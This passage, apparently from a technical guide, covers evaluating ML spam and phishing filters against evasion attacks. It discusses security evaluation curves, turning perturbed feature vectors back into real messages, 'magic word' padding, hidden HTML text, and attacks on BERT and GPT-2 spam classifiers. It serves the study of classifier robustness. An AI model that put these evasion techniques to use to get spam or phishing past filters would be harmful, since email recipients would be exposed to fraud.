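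A poor surrogate increases the distance an attacker must move a message to evade a linear target. Under an ℓ2 budget without bounds, the attacker moves against the surrogate's weights ŵ instead of the target's weights w. If θ is the angle between them, each unit of distance lowers the target's score by ‖w‖ cos θ instead of ‖w‖, so every message needs 1/cos θ times the budget. With cos θ = 0.8, that is 25% more. In the ten-message example, the number of caught messages that evade at a budget of 0.5 then drops from six to four, but at 1.0 it is still eight.

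The surrogate can be even less accurate for an ℓ1 attack. It only has to give its largest usable weight to a keyword that also has a large negative weight in the target, and errors in the other weights hardly matter at small budgets. This probably explains why 100 files were enough.

### Spam filters on the TREC 2007 emails

Biggio, Fumera and Roli ran a similar evaluation on real email from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. They took the first 20,000 messages in order of arrival, trained the filters on the first half and tested them on the second, so the results also reflected any changes in the mail over time.

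They compared eight filters, using a linear SVM and logistic regression with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 binary word features each. At each budget, they computed the exact optimal attack for an attacker who knew the weights and could insert or obfuscate words. They then plotted the partial area under the ROC curve, for false-positive rates up to 10%, against the budget.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. Under attack, the partial area fell to zero for all eight once 30 to 50 words had been changed, depending on the filter. A partial area of zero means that the filter would catch no altered spam even if the operator lowered the threshold until it blocked nearly 10% of ham.

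Lowd and Meek's attacker needed only nine words to get half of the blocked spam past a maximum entropy filter at one fixed threshold. The 30 to 50 words used against the later filters got all of the spam past every threshold in the range, so the larger number is not evidence that those filters were stronger.

The filters' curves declined at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 features was clearly the best at every budget above zero. A designer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to choose it over the other seven filters, and might have preferred one with 1,000 features because it is smaller.

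Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, used the same collection to test classifiers whose training anticipates an attacker. They compared four linear SVMs:

| Classifier | What training assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Standard SVM | no attacker |
| InvarSVM | changes up to a set number of features in the worst possible way |
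| NashSVM | plays a game against the classifier, in which each side makes a fixed choice |
| RNashSVM | plays a similar game, in which each side draws its choice from a probability distribution |

The filters used 1,000 binary word features. Rota Bulò and colleagues drew 1,000 training and 1,000 validation messages from the first 5,000 emails, and about 2,000 test messages from the next 5,000. They plotted the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over five repetitions. The simulated attacker minimized the score within the budget, whereas the game-based classifiers had trained against a different strategy.

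All four classifiers detected nearly all the spam when there was no attack. As the budget grew, only InvarSVM and RNashSVM did better than the standard SVM. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute this to these two classifiers' more even weights, which force the attacker to change more words. NashSVM had outperformed the standard SVM on handwritten digits but did not on spam, so modelling an attacker during training is evidently not enough by itself to improve detection under attack.

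Every classifier, including the standard SVM, was tuned for robustness by choosing the settings that maximized the area under its security evaluation curve on the validation messages. The comparison is therefore fair to the standard SVM.

A second experiment in the same paper, on 5,993 malicious and 5,951 legitimate PDF files, shows why the curve's starting point matters. The 114 features recorded whether each keyword was present, and the attacker could only add keywords. InvarSVM and RNashSVM were again much harder to evade, but this time they detected slightly fewer malicious files when there was no attack. If most files a detector scans have not been altered to evade it, that loss could outweigh the added robustness.

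### What a sound report states

Readers need to know how the evaluator set up an attack to interpret its success rate, because small differences in the set-up can change that rate substantially, as the toy examples show.

| Item to report | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Norm | At a budget of 0.5, six of the nine caught messages evade under ℓ2 but only three under ℓ1 |
| Feature scaling | An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows no added word on plain counts, but ten copies of a word on counts divided by 20 |
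| Bounds | Forbidding removals raises the six-word spam message's ℓ2 distance from 0.488 to 0.743 |
| Threshold | Lowering it by 0.3 cuts the false-negative rate at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from 70% to 50% |
| Error without an attack | One of the ten messages gets through unaltered |

The number of test messages also affects how precise the success rate is. A rate of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 caught messages and about 17 points with nine.

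Carlini and colleagues offer a checklist for evaluations, based on mistakes they had seen in published defenses. The checklist includes a precise description of the attacker, the accuracy without an attack, all the attack's settings, and a full curve of success against budget. They also recommend testing the attack itself, for example by checking that the success rate rises with a larger budget but not when the number of iterations is doubled. The budget check needs some leeway on a small test set, where a slightly larger budget may not change the success rate.

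An evaluator who runs several attacks should count a message as a success if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on six of nine messages, with four in common. Together they succeed on eight, or 89%, so reporting the 67% that each achieves alone would understate the true rate by at least 22 percentage points.

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, tests the attack programs instead of the classifiers. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers and gives each the same maximum number of queries to the model. For every image it keeps the shortest successful distance that any of the programs found. These distances form the best known curve, and each program's score, called its optimality, measures how close it comes to that curve:

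optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*).

A is the area under the classifier's accuracy curve when the program attacks it, and A* is the area under the best known curve. A₀ is the area if no attack succeeds. All three areas are measured up to the budget where the best known curve reaches zero. A program that always finds the best known distance scores 1, and one that never succeeds scores 0.

With a linear filter, the evaluator can use exact distances for A*. In the ten-message example, A₀ is 0.905 and A* is 0.407. The surrogate attack that needs 25% more budget gives an area of 0.483, so its optimality is 0.85. Over the whole range, A* is the average minimum distance of all ten messages, with the missed one counted as zero. Like any average, it can hide differences between filters, so it can't replace the curve.

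The scores on image classifiers vary widely, even between versions of the same attack. In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues report that AutoPGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the choice of loss function and the number of restarts. AttackBench doesn't rank attacks on text, so someone testing a spam filter can't assume that its top-ranked implementation will work.

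### The check at a very large budget

Carlini and colleagues also advise extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input. An attacker with no effective limit can replace a spam message with a ham message, so an attack that still fails at a huge budget probably has a fault. For attacks with no budget, they recommend reporting the distances instead of the success rate, which should be 100%.

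This reasoning holds for a linear filter if features can increase or decrease within a box that is the same for every message. Every message then has the same lowest reachable score, −4.0 in the six-word filter, so every message can evade the filter.

Under the additions-only constraint, the original spam words stay in the message, and the lowest reachable score differs from one message to the next. A message can evade only if the ham words have enough room to cancel its score:

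g(x⁰) < Σ |wᵢ| (uᵢ − xᵢ⁰),

where the sum runs over the words with negative weights and uᵢ is the upper bound of word i. In the six-word filter, the right-hand side is at most 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5. A message with "free", "prize" and "click" all at 1 and no ham words scores exactly 3.5. Adding all three ham words brings it to 0, which the filter still labels spam, so no budget is large enough. If one in ten of the caught messages were like this, a perfect attack would level off at 90%.

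An evaluator can tell such a limit from a programming error by setting every ham word in each surviving message to its upper bound and scoring the result. A score at or above the threshold means the message can't evade the classifier under these constraints, while a lower score means the attack missed a solution.

Even a genuine limit may depend on the caps. With word counts, a higher cap lets the attack raise the counts of ham words further, so messages the filter catches in the evaluation may get past it in practice unless the filter itself applies the evaluator's cap.

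## From a changed bag-of-words vector back to a message

The points on a security evaluation curve are vectors, but spammers send messages. An evaluator who concludes from a successful attack on a vector that a spammer could get past the filter relies on three premises:

1. The filter gives the changed vector a negative score.
2. Some message produces that vector, or a nearby one that also scores below zero.
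3. That message still serves its sender's purpose.

Anyone who has w and b can check the changed vector's score. The way the filter extracts features determines whether any message produces that vector. If one does, whether it still works depends mostly on the people who read it.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects, such as emails or phone apps, the problem space. Feature extraction maps each object to a vector. The attacker has to turn a vector back into an object, and usually no function does this. Many messages can share one vector, so a spammer can pick the most readable of them. But a gradient attack can easily end at one of the many vectors that don't correspond to any message.

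### Which vectors belong to a message

With binary word features, a sender can write a message that produces nearly any vector by including the words whose features should be 1 and leaving out the others. Zhang and colleagues' spam filter used binary features for only 500 of more than 20,000 words. The sender can also use any of the thousands of words the filter ignores, for instance to turn a list of added words into sentences.

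Word counts are nearly as easy to convert back, as long as the attack changes them by whole numbers. Biggio and colleagues say the feature vectors in their examples are straightforward to turn back into emails or PDF files. For example, an attacker can raise a PDF file's count of the keyword /Comment by inserting comments.

They add that some other features, such as n-grams, are hard to invert. An n-gram is a run of n neighboring items. For example, a filter might have one feature for every pair of adjacent words. A sender who puts "project meeting" after "free gift" also creates the pair "gift project", whether or not that pair helps the message evade the filter.

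Length-normalized TF-IDF makes the features depend on each other even without n-grams. Suppose a message contains two vocabulary words with raw TF-IDF values of 3 and 4. Its raw length is 5, so its normalized vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the third position belongs to the absent word "meeting". One "meeting" has a raw value of 5. Adding it makes the raw vector (3, 4, 5), with a length of 7.07, and the normalized vector becomes (0.42, 0.57, 0.71). All three features have changed, and the vector has moved an ℓ2 distance of 0.77. Word counts are whole numbers, so this is the smallest move the sender can make by adding "meeting" to this message.

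Let the filter's weights for these words be 1, 1 and −1, with a bias of −0.8. The original message scores 0.6. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, the best feature-space attack moves each feature by 0.23 and reaches (0.37, 0.57, 0.23), which scores −0.09, so the evaluator records a success. But no message produces this vector, because its length is 0.72 and every message vector has length 1.

No message made of these words evades the filter at this budget, even though the feature-space attack succeeds. The original vector is at an angle of 36.1° to w. Two unit vectors 0.4 apart differ in angle by 23.1°, so a document within the budget can be at most 59.1° from w. Its score is at least ‖w‖ cos 59.1° − 0.8 = 0.09, so the filter labels it spam.

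A spammer can still evade the filter easily. Adding "meeting" once brings the score to −0.52, at a distance of 0.77. Although the evaluator would correctly conclude that the filter can be evaded, their estimate of the required budget would be wrong.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features for changes that come with a real edit without the attacker choosing them. In the example, the attacker wants to raise "meeting" to 0.71, and the side effect lowers the other two features by 0.18 and 0.23. This lowers the score by a further 0.41 because both are spam words. If they had been ham words, the same decreases would have raised the score. Pierazzi and colleagues note that side effects follow no particular direction of the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack.

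Normalization also lets a spammer evade the filter with neutral words, which have a weight of zero. Suppose the spammer adds three different neutral words, each with a raw value of 5. The raw length rises from 5 to 10, the values of the spam words shrink to 0.3 and 0.4, and the score falls to −0.1. The gradient at the original message does not reveal this option. Adding a whole word lengthens the vector considerably, but the gradient reflects only the effect of adding a tiny amount, which lengthens it by almost nothing. The gradient for an absent neutral word is therefore zero, even when the program computes it through the normalization.

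Biggio and colleagues suggest a way around the inversion problem, which is to edit the real object at every step so that its vector comes as close as possible to where the descent would go next. For a linear filter on TF-IDF features, the attacker can do better and score the edits directly. If v is the raw vector and one copy of an absent word i has raw value aᵢ, the score after adding that copy is

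(w·v + wᵢaᵢ) / √(‖v‖² + aᵢ²) + b.

In one pass through the vocabulary, the attacker computes the exact score that would result from adding each word. The attacker adds the best word, updates v and repeats. Every vector produced this way corresponds to a message, so the attacker doesn't have to convert a successful vector back into one. The final set of words may not be the best possible, because each addition changes the effect of the next.

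### What a feature-space test can still prove

An unrealizable attack can still be useful as a worst case. If the feasible set contains the vector of every message the spammer could send, none of those messages can score below the lowest score in the set. If that lowest score is zero or more, no message evades the filter. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists, provided that the feature-space constraints follow from the limits on real objects.

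This kind of test is much more conclusive when the attack fails than when it succeeds. If it fails, no real message within the budget can evade the filter, at least for a linear score, where the evaluator can compute the true minimum. A successful attack shows only that such a message may exist. In the example above, a budget of 0.77 covers the message with one added "meeting". The feature-space optimum at that budget is −0.73 and the real message scores −0.52, so the bound is correct but pessimistic.

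Evasion in feature space carries over to real objects when the attacker can set each feature independently to any allowed value, as with the pixels of an image. Pierazzi and colleagues add that if only some features can be set this way, the attacker can search over those alone. In a binary bag-of-words filter, these are the vocabulary words that the sender can add without spoiling the message.

The worst-case reading fails when the feasible set excludes messages that a spammer could send, which can easily happen with a small budget. With the bias in the example changed to −0.5, the original message scores 0.9. The best attack within a budget of 0.4 lowers the score only to 0.21, so the filter looks safe. But adding "meeting" once lowers it to −0.22. This real edit moves the vector by 0.77, which exceeds the budget, so the test excludes it.

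Training-data caps and the additions-only rule can also exclude real messages. An evaluator who wants a guarantee should therefore start from the edits a spammer can make and choose a set large enough to contain all the resulting vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize an earlier attack on Android malware detectors partly because it capped the feature-space distance, a limit they consider less relevant for an attacker who edits real apps.

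### Attackers who can write to the features

Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, defend feature-space attacks on different grounds. They study phishing website detectors, which convert a page into features, such as the length of its web address, and pass them to a trained model. Their term "evasion space" covers the three places where an attacker can interfere, which are the website itself, the conversion, and the finished features just before they reach the model. An attacker who can overwrite the finished features doesn't need a website that produces them, so the inversion problem doesn't arise.

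Some of these changes also produce realistic vectors. If an attacker overwrites an address length of 40 with 20, a real website could have produced the resulting vector by using a shorter address, but no website has an address length of 0. Yuan and colleagues therefore object to dismissing every feature-space attack as unrealizable.

They admit that this kind of access is hard to get, and give the example of an attacker who has compromised a device that runs its own detector. Spammers rarely have such access, because mail filters usually run on the provider's servers. An intruder who could rewrite feature vectors there could probably change the verdict as well. Assuming this access does mean that the changed vector can reach the classifier, but the evaluator then demonstrates a danger from intruders without measuring the danger from people who only send email.

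Yuan and colleagues tested 18 detectors against 12 attacks, and their results suggest that attacks are much more effective when the attacker can change the features as well as the website. Low-effort changes to the website itself reduced detection by a statistically significant 3–10%, and some detectors showed no significant loss against the most realistic attacks. When the attacker could change both the website and the features, the detection rate of one detector fell from 0.95 to 0.

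### Whether the message still works

A realizable vector is useless to a spammer if its message no longer sells anything. Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack on real objects to state four things, which apply fairly directly to email.

| Constraint | Meaning for a spam message |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | which edits the sender can make, such as adding words but not deleting the link |
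| Preserved semantics | the offer and the link are still there and still work |
| Plausibility | a reader doesn't take the message for nonsense |
| Robustness to preprocessing | cleaning the message before classification doesn't undo the edits |

In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the last of these with "absent artifacts".

Staying within a distance budget does not guarantee that a message meets any of the four constraints: available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. For example, ten added words can be harmless at the bottom of an email but spoil its subject line. A program can check that a link still works, but plausibility is harder to automate, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that researchers often rely on human judges for it.

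Senders can avoid part of the problem by hiding the added words. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) studies how attackers use HTML and CSS, the code that controls an email's appearance, to hide text from the recipient. This lets them produce many versions of one malicious email, some of which may get past a filter. Hiding the added words leaves the visible sales pitch unchanged, but it doesn't work against a filter that discards invisible text before extracting features.

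Delivery can also undo an edit. As part of its tests of text-message filters, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checks whether imperceptible changes to a message survive transmission and display on an Android phone and an iPhone.

The best evidence that an attacker can meet all these demands against a linear classifier comes from malware. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear SVM that records the presence or absence of components in Android apps, so its features have the same form as binary word features. Their attacker knows the weights and wants to add the features that count most towards a harmless verdict. To add one, the program finds a harmless app that has it and copies the code that uses it, along with that code's dependencies, into the malicious app. The dependencies add other features as side effects. The attack removes nothing from the malicious app, so its malicious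 function stays intact.

The method produced thousands of working apps that evaded both DREBIN and a version hardened by spreading its weights more evenly, taking a few minutes per app on average. For that classifier, a program could therefore turn a changed vector back into a working app. The equivalent for spam would be to paste in whole sentences from real ham that contain the wanted words. The result would still have to get past the recipient, because people read emails but don't usually read an app's code.

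### Turning perturbed features into added words

*Crafting Adversarial Email Content against Machine Learning Based Spam Email Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used PGD on a spam filter and then translated the result into text. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes two methods tried for this translation. One edits the email so that its TF-IDF values approximate those of the attacked vector. The other adds a set of special words to the original email instead of matching the vector. *Adversarial Email Generation against Spam Detection Models through Feature Perturbation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) developed the second method further.

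Tang and Li, whose 2025 paper *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* reuses the method, describe how to find these "magic words":

1. Train an SVM on the TF-IDF vectors of 64% of the emails.
2. Take random spam from a further 16% and run PGD on its vectors until the SVM labels some of them ham.
3. List the words whose features changed most in the successful attacks.
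4. List the words that occur in ham but never in spam.
5. Keep the words that are on both lists, and add them to spam from the remaining 20%.

Intersecting the lists removes most of the changes a spammer couldn't make. PGD also lowers the features of spam words, which the spammer might need to keep, but the list of ham-only words contains no spam words. The remaining words were all absent from the attacked spam, so PGD can only have raised their features from zero, and the spammer can reproduce an increase by adding the word to the message.

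The padded email's vector differs from the one PGD found because the padding adds whole words, the same ones to every message, and normalization shrinks the values of the other words. Even if PGD's vector evades the filter, the email may not, so the experimenter has to run the filter again on the edited text.

If the SVM is linear, PGD adds nothing to this procedure. The optimal ℓ2 attack gives the largest increases to the words with the most negative weights, which the attacker can find by sorting w.

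That ranking isn't quite right for choosing words to type, because it ignores how far one copy of a word moves the vector. Suppose two ham words could be added to the earlier message with raw values 3 and 4 and a bias of −0.8. The first has a weight of −1 and a raw value of 3 per copy, and the second has a weight of −0.8 and a raw value of 5. PGD changes the first word's coordinate more, but typing that word once gives a score of −0.11, while typing the second once gives −0.38. The formula for scoring single additions accounts for how far each copy moves the vector.

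Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on Enron emails, with an SVM, a nearest-neighbor classifier, decision trees and logistic regression. Cheng and colleagues used three collections of emails and included two kinds of embedding features. They tested the words on the SVM from which the words came, on SVMs with different features, and on other types of classifier. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that the attack significantly degraded the filters' accuracy, and Tang and Li report that it was effective in all three settings. These results are direct evidence that some successful feature-space attacks lead to real text that evades a filter, although none of the tests measured whether a recipient would still respond to the email.

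The words show how much the attack depends on the ham. For the Enron emails, Tang and Li found 11 words, among them "kaminski", "erisk" and "enrononline". For Ling-Spam, whose ham comes from a linguistics mailing list, they found 23, including "phonetic", "grammar" and "workshop". A filter trained on a hospital's mail would be unlikely to treat "phonetic" as a sign of ham, so a spammer needs mail that resembles the target's to find such words.

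For a collection of text messages, the method produced 69 words. Tang and Li didn't test them because adding so many words would change the nature of a short message. Adding them could have produced the changed vector, but the result would no longer have been a usable text message.

### The same words against GPT-2 and BERT

Tang and Li tested whether magic words found using an SVM also fool language models. They fine-tuned two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, to separate spam from ham, then inserted the words at different places in the test spam. The table shows the false-negative rates after two rounds of training.

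| Position of the words | GPT-2, Enron | BERT, Enron | GPT-2, Ling-Spam | BERT, Ling-Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the email | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 16.9% | 32.7% | 22.5% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% | 20.4% | 12.2% |
| End of the email | 5.4% | 2.8% | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| No added words | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 1.9% |

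Models trained for one round showed the same pattern. Adding words at the end of Enron spam barely changed the rate, which went from 1.15% to 1.47% for GPT-2 and from 3.51% to 3.64% for BERT. Tang and Li also worked the magic words into grammatical sentences, expecting these to work better against language models. The sentences did somewhat better than loose words when placed after the first sentence of an email, with rates of 38–53%, but had no consistent advantage further down.

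Tang and Li argue that position matters because words at the start influence how a language model processes everything after them and overshadow the real signs of spam. This explanation fits GPT-2, which reads from left to right, better than BERT, which relates every word to the words on both sides of it, yet both models missed all the spam when the words came first.

A simpler explanation is that the model never receives any of the spam. Tang and Li cut every input to 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Their magic sentence for Enron has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, so it takes up at least 34 tokens, and more if the tokenizer splits any of the unusual names. Placed at the start, it fills the whole input. The model then gets the same input for every attacked email, so the false-negative rate can only be 0% or 100%.

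The loose words probably have much the same effect. Tokenizers usually break rare names like "reactionsnet" into pieces. The 11 Enron words, at two or three tokens each, take up 22 to 33 tokens and leave little or no room for the spam. The 23 words for Ling-Spam also include several rare names, so they probably fill the input too.

The same limit can explain the low rates when the magic words are inserted at the end. In any email longer than 32 tokens, words at the end are cut off, so the model's output doesn't change. For insertions elsewhere in the email, the result depends on how much text comes before them. After a first sentence of "Hello", the magic words take up most of the input, but after one of 40 tokens, they are all cut off. Truncation would therefore make the rate fall steadily with position, whether or not the words have any special effect on the model.

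Truncation may not explain everything. The rate for GPT-2 on Enron rose from 0.9% to 5.4% when words were added at the end, which can't happen in emails that are cut off before the added words. Short emails may be responsible. But the unattacked rates are hard to compare with the others. On Ling-Spam, every rate for inserted words corresponds to a whole number of messages out of 98, while the unattacked rates of 3.31% and 1.89% do not. Tang and Li must have calculated them on different messages or in a different way, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

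Two more runs would help separate the explanations. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens and GPT-2 up to 1,024, so the experimenters could lengthen the input until most emails fit with the added words. If the rate for words added at the start stayed near 100%, truncation wouldn't be the cause. They could also keep the 32-token limit and insert ordinary ham text of the same length. If that worked equally well, the spammer wouldn't need an SVM or a gradient, because any innocent opening would hide the spam from the model.

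The experiment shows a serious weakness in filters that read only the beginning of an email, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that words found by attacking an SVM also fool language models. Tang and Li point out that the best position for the words, at the start of the email, has a drawback for spammers, because a recipient who first sees a string of unrelated names will probably delete the email. Hiding the words with formatting might avoid this, but they didn't test it.

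Position also mattered in a smaller comparison, though far less. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a research poster, describes adding harmless words and phrases such as "meeting", "report" and "thanks" to phishing emails. The detection rate fell from 99.7% to 95.9% when the words were at the start and to 99.0% when they were at the end. Having a language model rewrite the whole email in a polished professional style lowered it to 88.0%. The rewritten email is already a real message, so the attacker doesn't have to work back from a vector and only needs to make sure the rewrite keeps the bait.

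## Attacks on embedding features

Each feature in a bag-of-words vector stands for a known word, so an attacker can see which words a change to the vector involves. A filter built on embeddings converts a message into hundreds or thousands of real numbers that don't correspond to individual words. An attacker who finds values that better evade the filter still doesn't know what text would produce them.

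### From words to dense vectors

The simplest way to embed a whole message is to average the vectors of its words. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, built phishing detectors on such averages. They took their word vectors, of 100 numbers each, from two methods that place words used in similar contexts close together. They trained Word2Vec themselves and downloaded GloVe vectors already trained on six billion words. The message's vector is

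x = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n,

where n counts the words that have a vector. The program ignores all other words.

On emails from a later period than the training data, logistic regression caught 86% of the phishing with averaged Word2Vec vectors and 70% with TF-IDF features. Its precision fell from 90% to 82%. The TF-IDF features covered only 100 terms, far fewer than a normal vocabulary, so these figures don't show which representation is better in general.

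Doc2Vec learns a vector for each training document along with the word vectors, and fits a vector to each new message by a short optimization, so no simple formula gives the effect of adding one word. A sentence encoder is a neural network that reads the text in order and outputs a single vector, often of around 1,000 numbers. It can give "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" different vectors, which an average of word vectors can't.

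Nearly every coordinate of these embedding vectors is nonzero, and many are negative. Adding a word raises some coordinates and lowers others, so a lower bound on each feature can no longer express the additions-only constraint.

A single embedding coordinate also has no fixed meaning. In GloVe, for example, Kulal and colleagues describe training as making the dot product of two word vectors approximate the logarithm of the probability that the words occur together. Rotating all the vectors in the same way changes their coordinates but leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the data equally well.

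### Choosing a range and a norm

Evaluators usually take the bounds for embedding features from the training data. For example, SecML's evasion tutorial, which uses artificial two-dimensional data, scales each feature so that its training minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 1, then confines the attack to that range. The user can switch the bounds off.

The extremes depend on which messages are in the training set. Suppose a coordinate runs from −0.8 to 0.6, a range of 1.4. A change of 0.4 after scaling is then a change of 0.56 in the embedding. If one odd message had a value of 2.0, the range would double to 2.8, and the same budget would let the attacker move this coordinate by 1.12.

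Each coordinate of an averaged word vector must lie between that coordinate's lowest and highest values in the vocabulary's word vectors, regardless of the training messages. This range is much wider than the one in the training messages, because averaging cancels much of the variation between words. Averages of 50 unrelated word vectors vary only about a seventh as much as single word vectors do (1/√50). A message that repeats one word can therefore fall far outside the training range, and an evaluator who uses that range as the box constraint leaves such messages out of the test.

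Some sentence encoders scale their output to length 1, so each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. With 1,024 coordinates, however, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.03, so these bounds hardly restrict the attack.

Sparse attacks with an ℓ0 or ℓ1 budget make little sense here because one added word changes practically every coordinate. The ℓ2 distance is easier to justify because rotating the embedding doesn't affect it. For example, a 45° rotation turns a change of (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Its ℓ2 length is still 1, but its ℓ1 length rises to 1.41 and its ℓ∞ length falls to 0.71.

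Researchers also use ℓ∞ budgets, mainly because they are easy to enforce by clipping. But an ℓ∞ budget allows a much larger change in ℓ2 distance than an ℓ2 budget of the same size. For example, moving 100 coordinates by 0.4 each stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 but produces an ℓ2 distance of 4.

As with word features, a budget means little under any norm unless the evaluator also states the scale of the vectors.

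### Adding words to an average

Suppose a spammer adds k copies of a word with vector v to a message of n words with average x. The new average is (nx + kv)/(n + k), so the message moves by

k/(n + k) · (v − x).

Suppose the message has 50 words and scores 0.6, v is at an ℓ2 distance of 5 from x, and the budget is 0.4. Suppose also that a message containing only the added word would score g(v) = −4.4.

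| Copies added | Distance moved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 2.50 | −1.90 |

At most four copies fit within the budget. As with unit-length TF-IDF, a longer message allows more copies, and a 500-word message would allow 43.

An attacker who can change the vector directly can evade the classifier within this budget. If w has length 2, moving the vector by 0.4 directly against w lowers the score by 0.8, from 0.6 to −0.2. Adding the word moves the vector at an angle of 60° to that direction, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 1 instead of 2. The spammer would need seven copies of the word to evade the classifier, and adding that many moves the vector farther than the budget allows.

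Most vectors within the budget don't correspond to any message, because there are infinitely many vectors but only finitely many emails of, say, up to 60 words. To match the attack's best vector, the added words would have to move the average word embedding in exactly the direction opposite to the classifier's weight vector w.

A spammer doesn't have to match that vector, however. The filter's verdict depends only on the score, and the score of an average is the average of the word scores:

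g(x) = [g(v₁) + g(v₂) + … + g(vₙ)] / n.

A linear filter on averaged vectors therefore gives each word a fixed score, as a linear filter on word counts does, but divides the total by the message's length. The spammer can find the word with the lowest score g(v) and add copies of it until the average falls below zero. In the example this takes seven copies, since the number must exceed 50 × 0.6/4.4 ≈ 6.8. If no other word scores below −4.4, adding fewer than seven words cannot evade the filter.

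Repeating the best word requires the fewest additions, but mixing words may move the message a shorter distance. Suppose six other words have the same score as the best word and are equally far from x, and that the seven words' sideways movements, which don't affect the score, are at right angles to one another. Adding each word once lowers the score to −0.01, as seven copies of one word do. But the sideways movements no longer point the same way, so the message moves only 0.37, which is within the budget. An evaluator who tried only repeated words would miss this attack. Real ham words such as "meeting" and "agenda" tend to have similar vectors, so mixing them would shorten the distance less.

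Similar vectors also help the spammer because they have similar scores. If w has length 2, the scores of two words 0.5 apart differ by at most 1, so a spammer who finds one good word can find others near it. If the filter uses downloaded vectors, these nearby words can include some that never occurred in its training mail. A bag-of-words filter would ignore such words.

Misspelling a word usually removes it from the average, since a string like "fr3e" is unlikely to have a vector. If a word's vector is at distance 5 from the average of a 50-word message, removing the word moves the average by 5/49, or about 0.10. Kulal and colleagues tested their detectors against edits of this kind, including swapped letters and lookalike characters. As a defense, they corrected spelling and split run-together words before computing the vectors.

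A word found only in ham is likely to lower a message's spam score however the filter represents text. This may explain why the "magic words" of Cheng and colleagues transferred between SVMs with different features. Hotoğlu and colleagues list these features as TF-IDF, Word2Vec and Doc2Vec.

### Perturbing embeddings inside a neural network

With a sentence encoder, an evaluator can perturb either the encoder's output or the token embeddings inside the encoder. The classifier takes the encoder's output as its input, so if the encoder is frozen (its weights stay fixed) and the classifier is linear, the exact solutions for linear filters apply. The score is a nonlinear function of the token embeddings, so perturbing them requires an iterative method such as PGD.

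A distance budget on the token embeddings can't be compared directly with a budget on their average. In a small test with a frozen BERT encoder, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) adds the same vector to every token embedding and scales it until the average has moved a chosen distance. With 64 tokens and a vector of length 0.1, the average moves by 0.1, but the ℓ2 distance over all the token embeddings together is 0.8.

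Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained neural networks on word embeddings perturbed within an ℓ2 budget. They first normalized the embeddings, because a network could otherwise learn embeddings so large that the perturbations became negligible. They noted that a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They therefore proposed the method to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defense. On movie reviews, one version reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

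Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, turned such perturbations back into text. Their method, T-PGD, uses a BERT model that the attacker has trained as a surrogate:

1. Mask one random word, convert the sentence into token embeddings and add a small random perturbation.
2. Pass the perturbed embeddings through the first several layers of BERT.
3. Decode the result into words with the masked-language-model head, the part of BERT that learned to fill in missing words during its original training.
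4. If the decoded sentence is new and closer to the original than every earlier candidate, by an automatic measure of similarity, submit it to the target classifier. Stop if the label changes, the similarity is high enough and no word has become its opposite.
5. Otherwise, take a gradient step that raises the surrogate's loss, return the perturbation to its ℓ2 budget, and go back to step 2.

Each new step starts from the perturbed embeddings instead of the decoded words, so steps too small to change any word can add up until the decoder chooses a different one. The loss also includes a term that rewards accurate decoding. Against a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of movie reviews, the attack succeeded on 97% of the sentences, with an average similarity to the original of 0.92. Without the decoding term, it succeeded on 100%, but average similarity fell to 0.79. With random perturbations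 instead of gradient steps, it succeeded on only 47%.

The 97% figure overstates how often the classifier was wrong. Three human judges labeled 100 original sentences and 100 attacked ones, and they gave the original label to 92% of the originals but only 68% of the attacked sentences. The attack therefore probably reversed or obscured the sentiment in about a quarter of cases, and in those cases a changed label isn't clearly an error.

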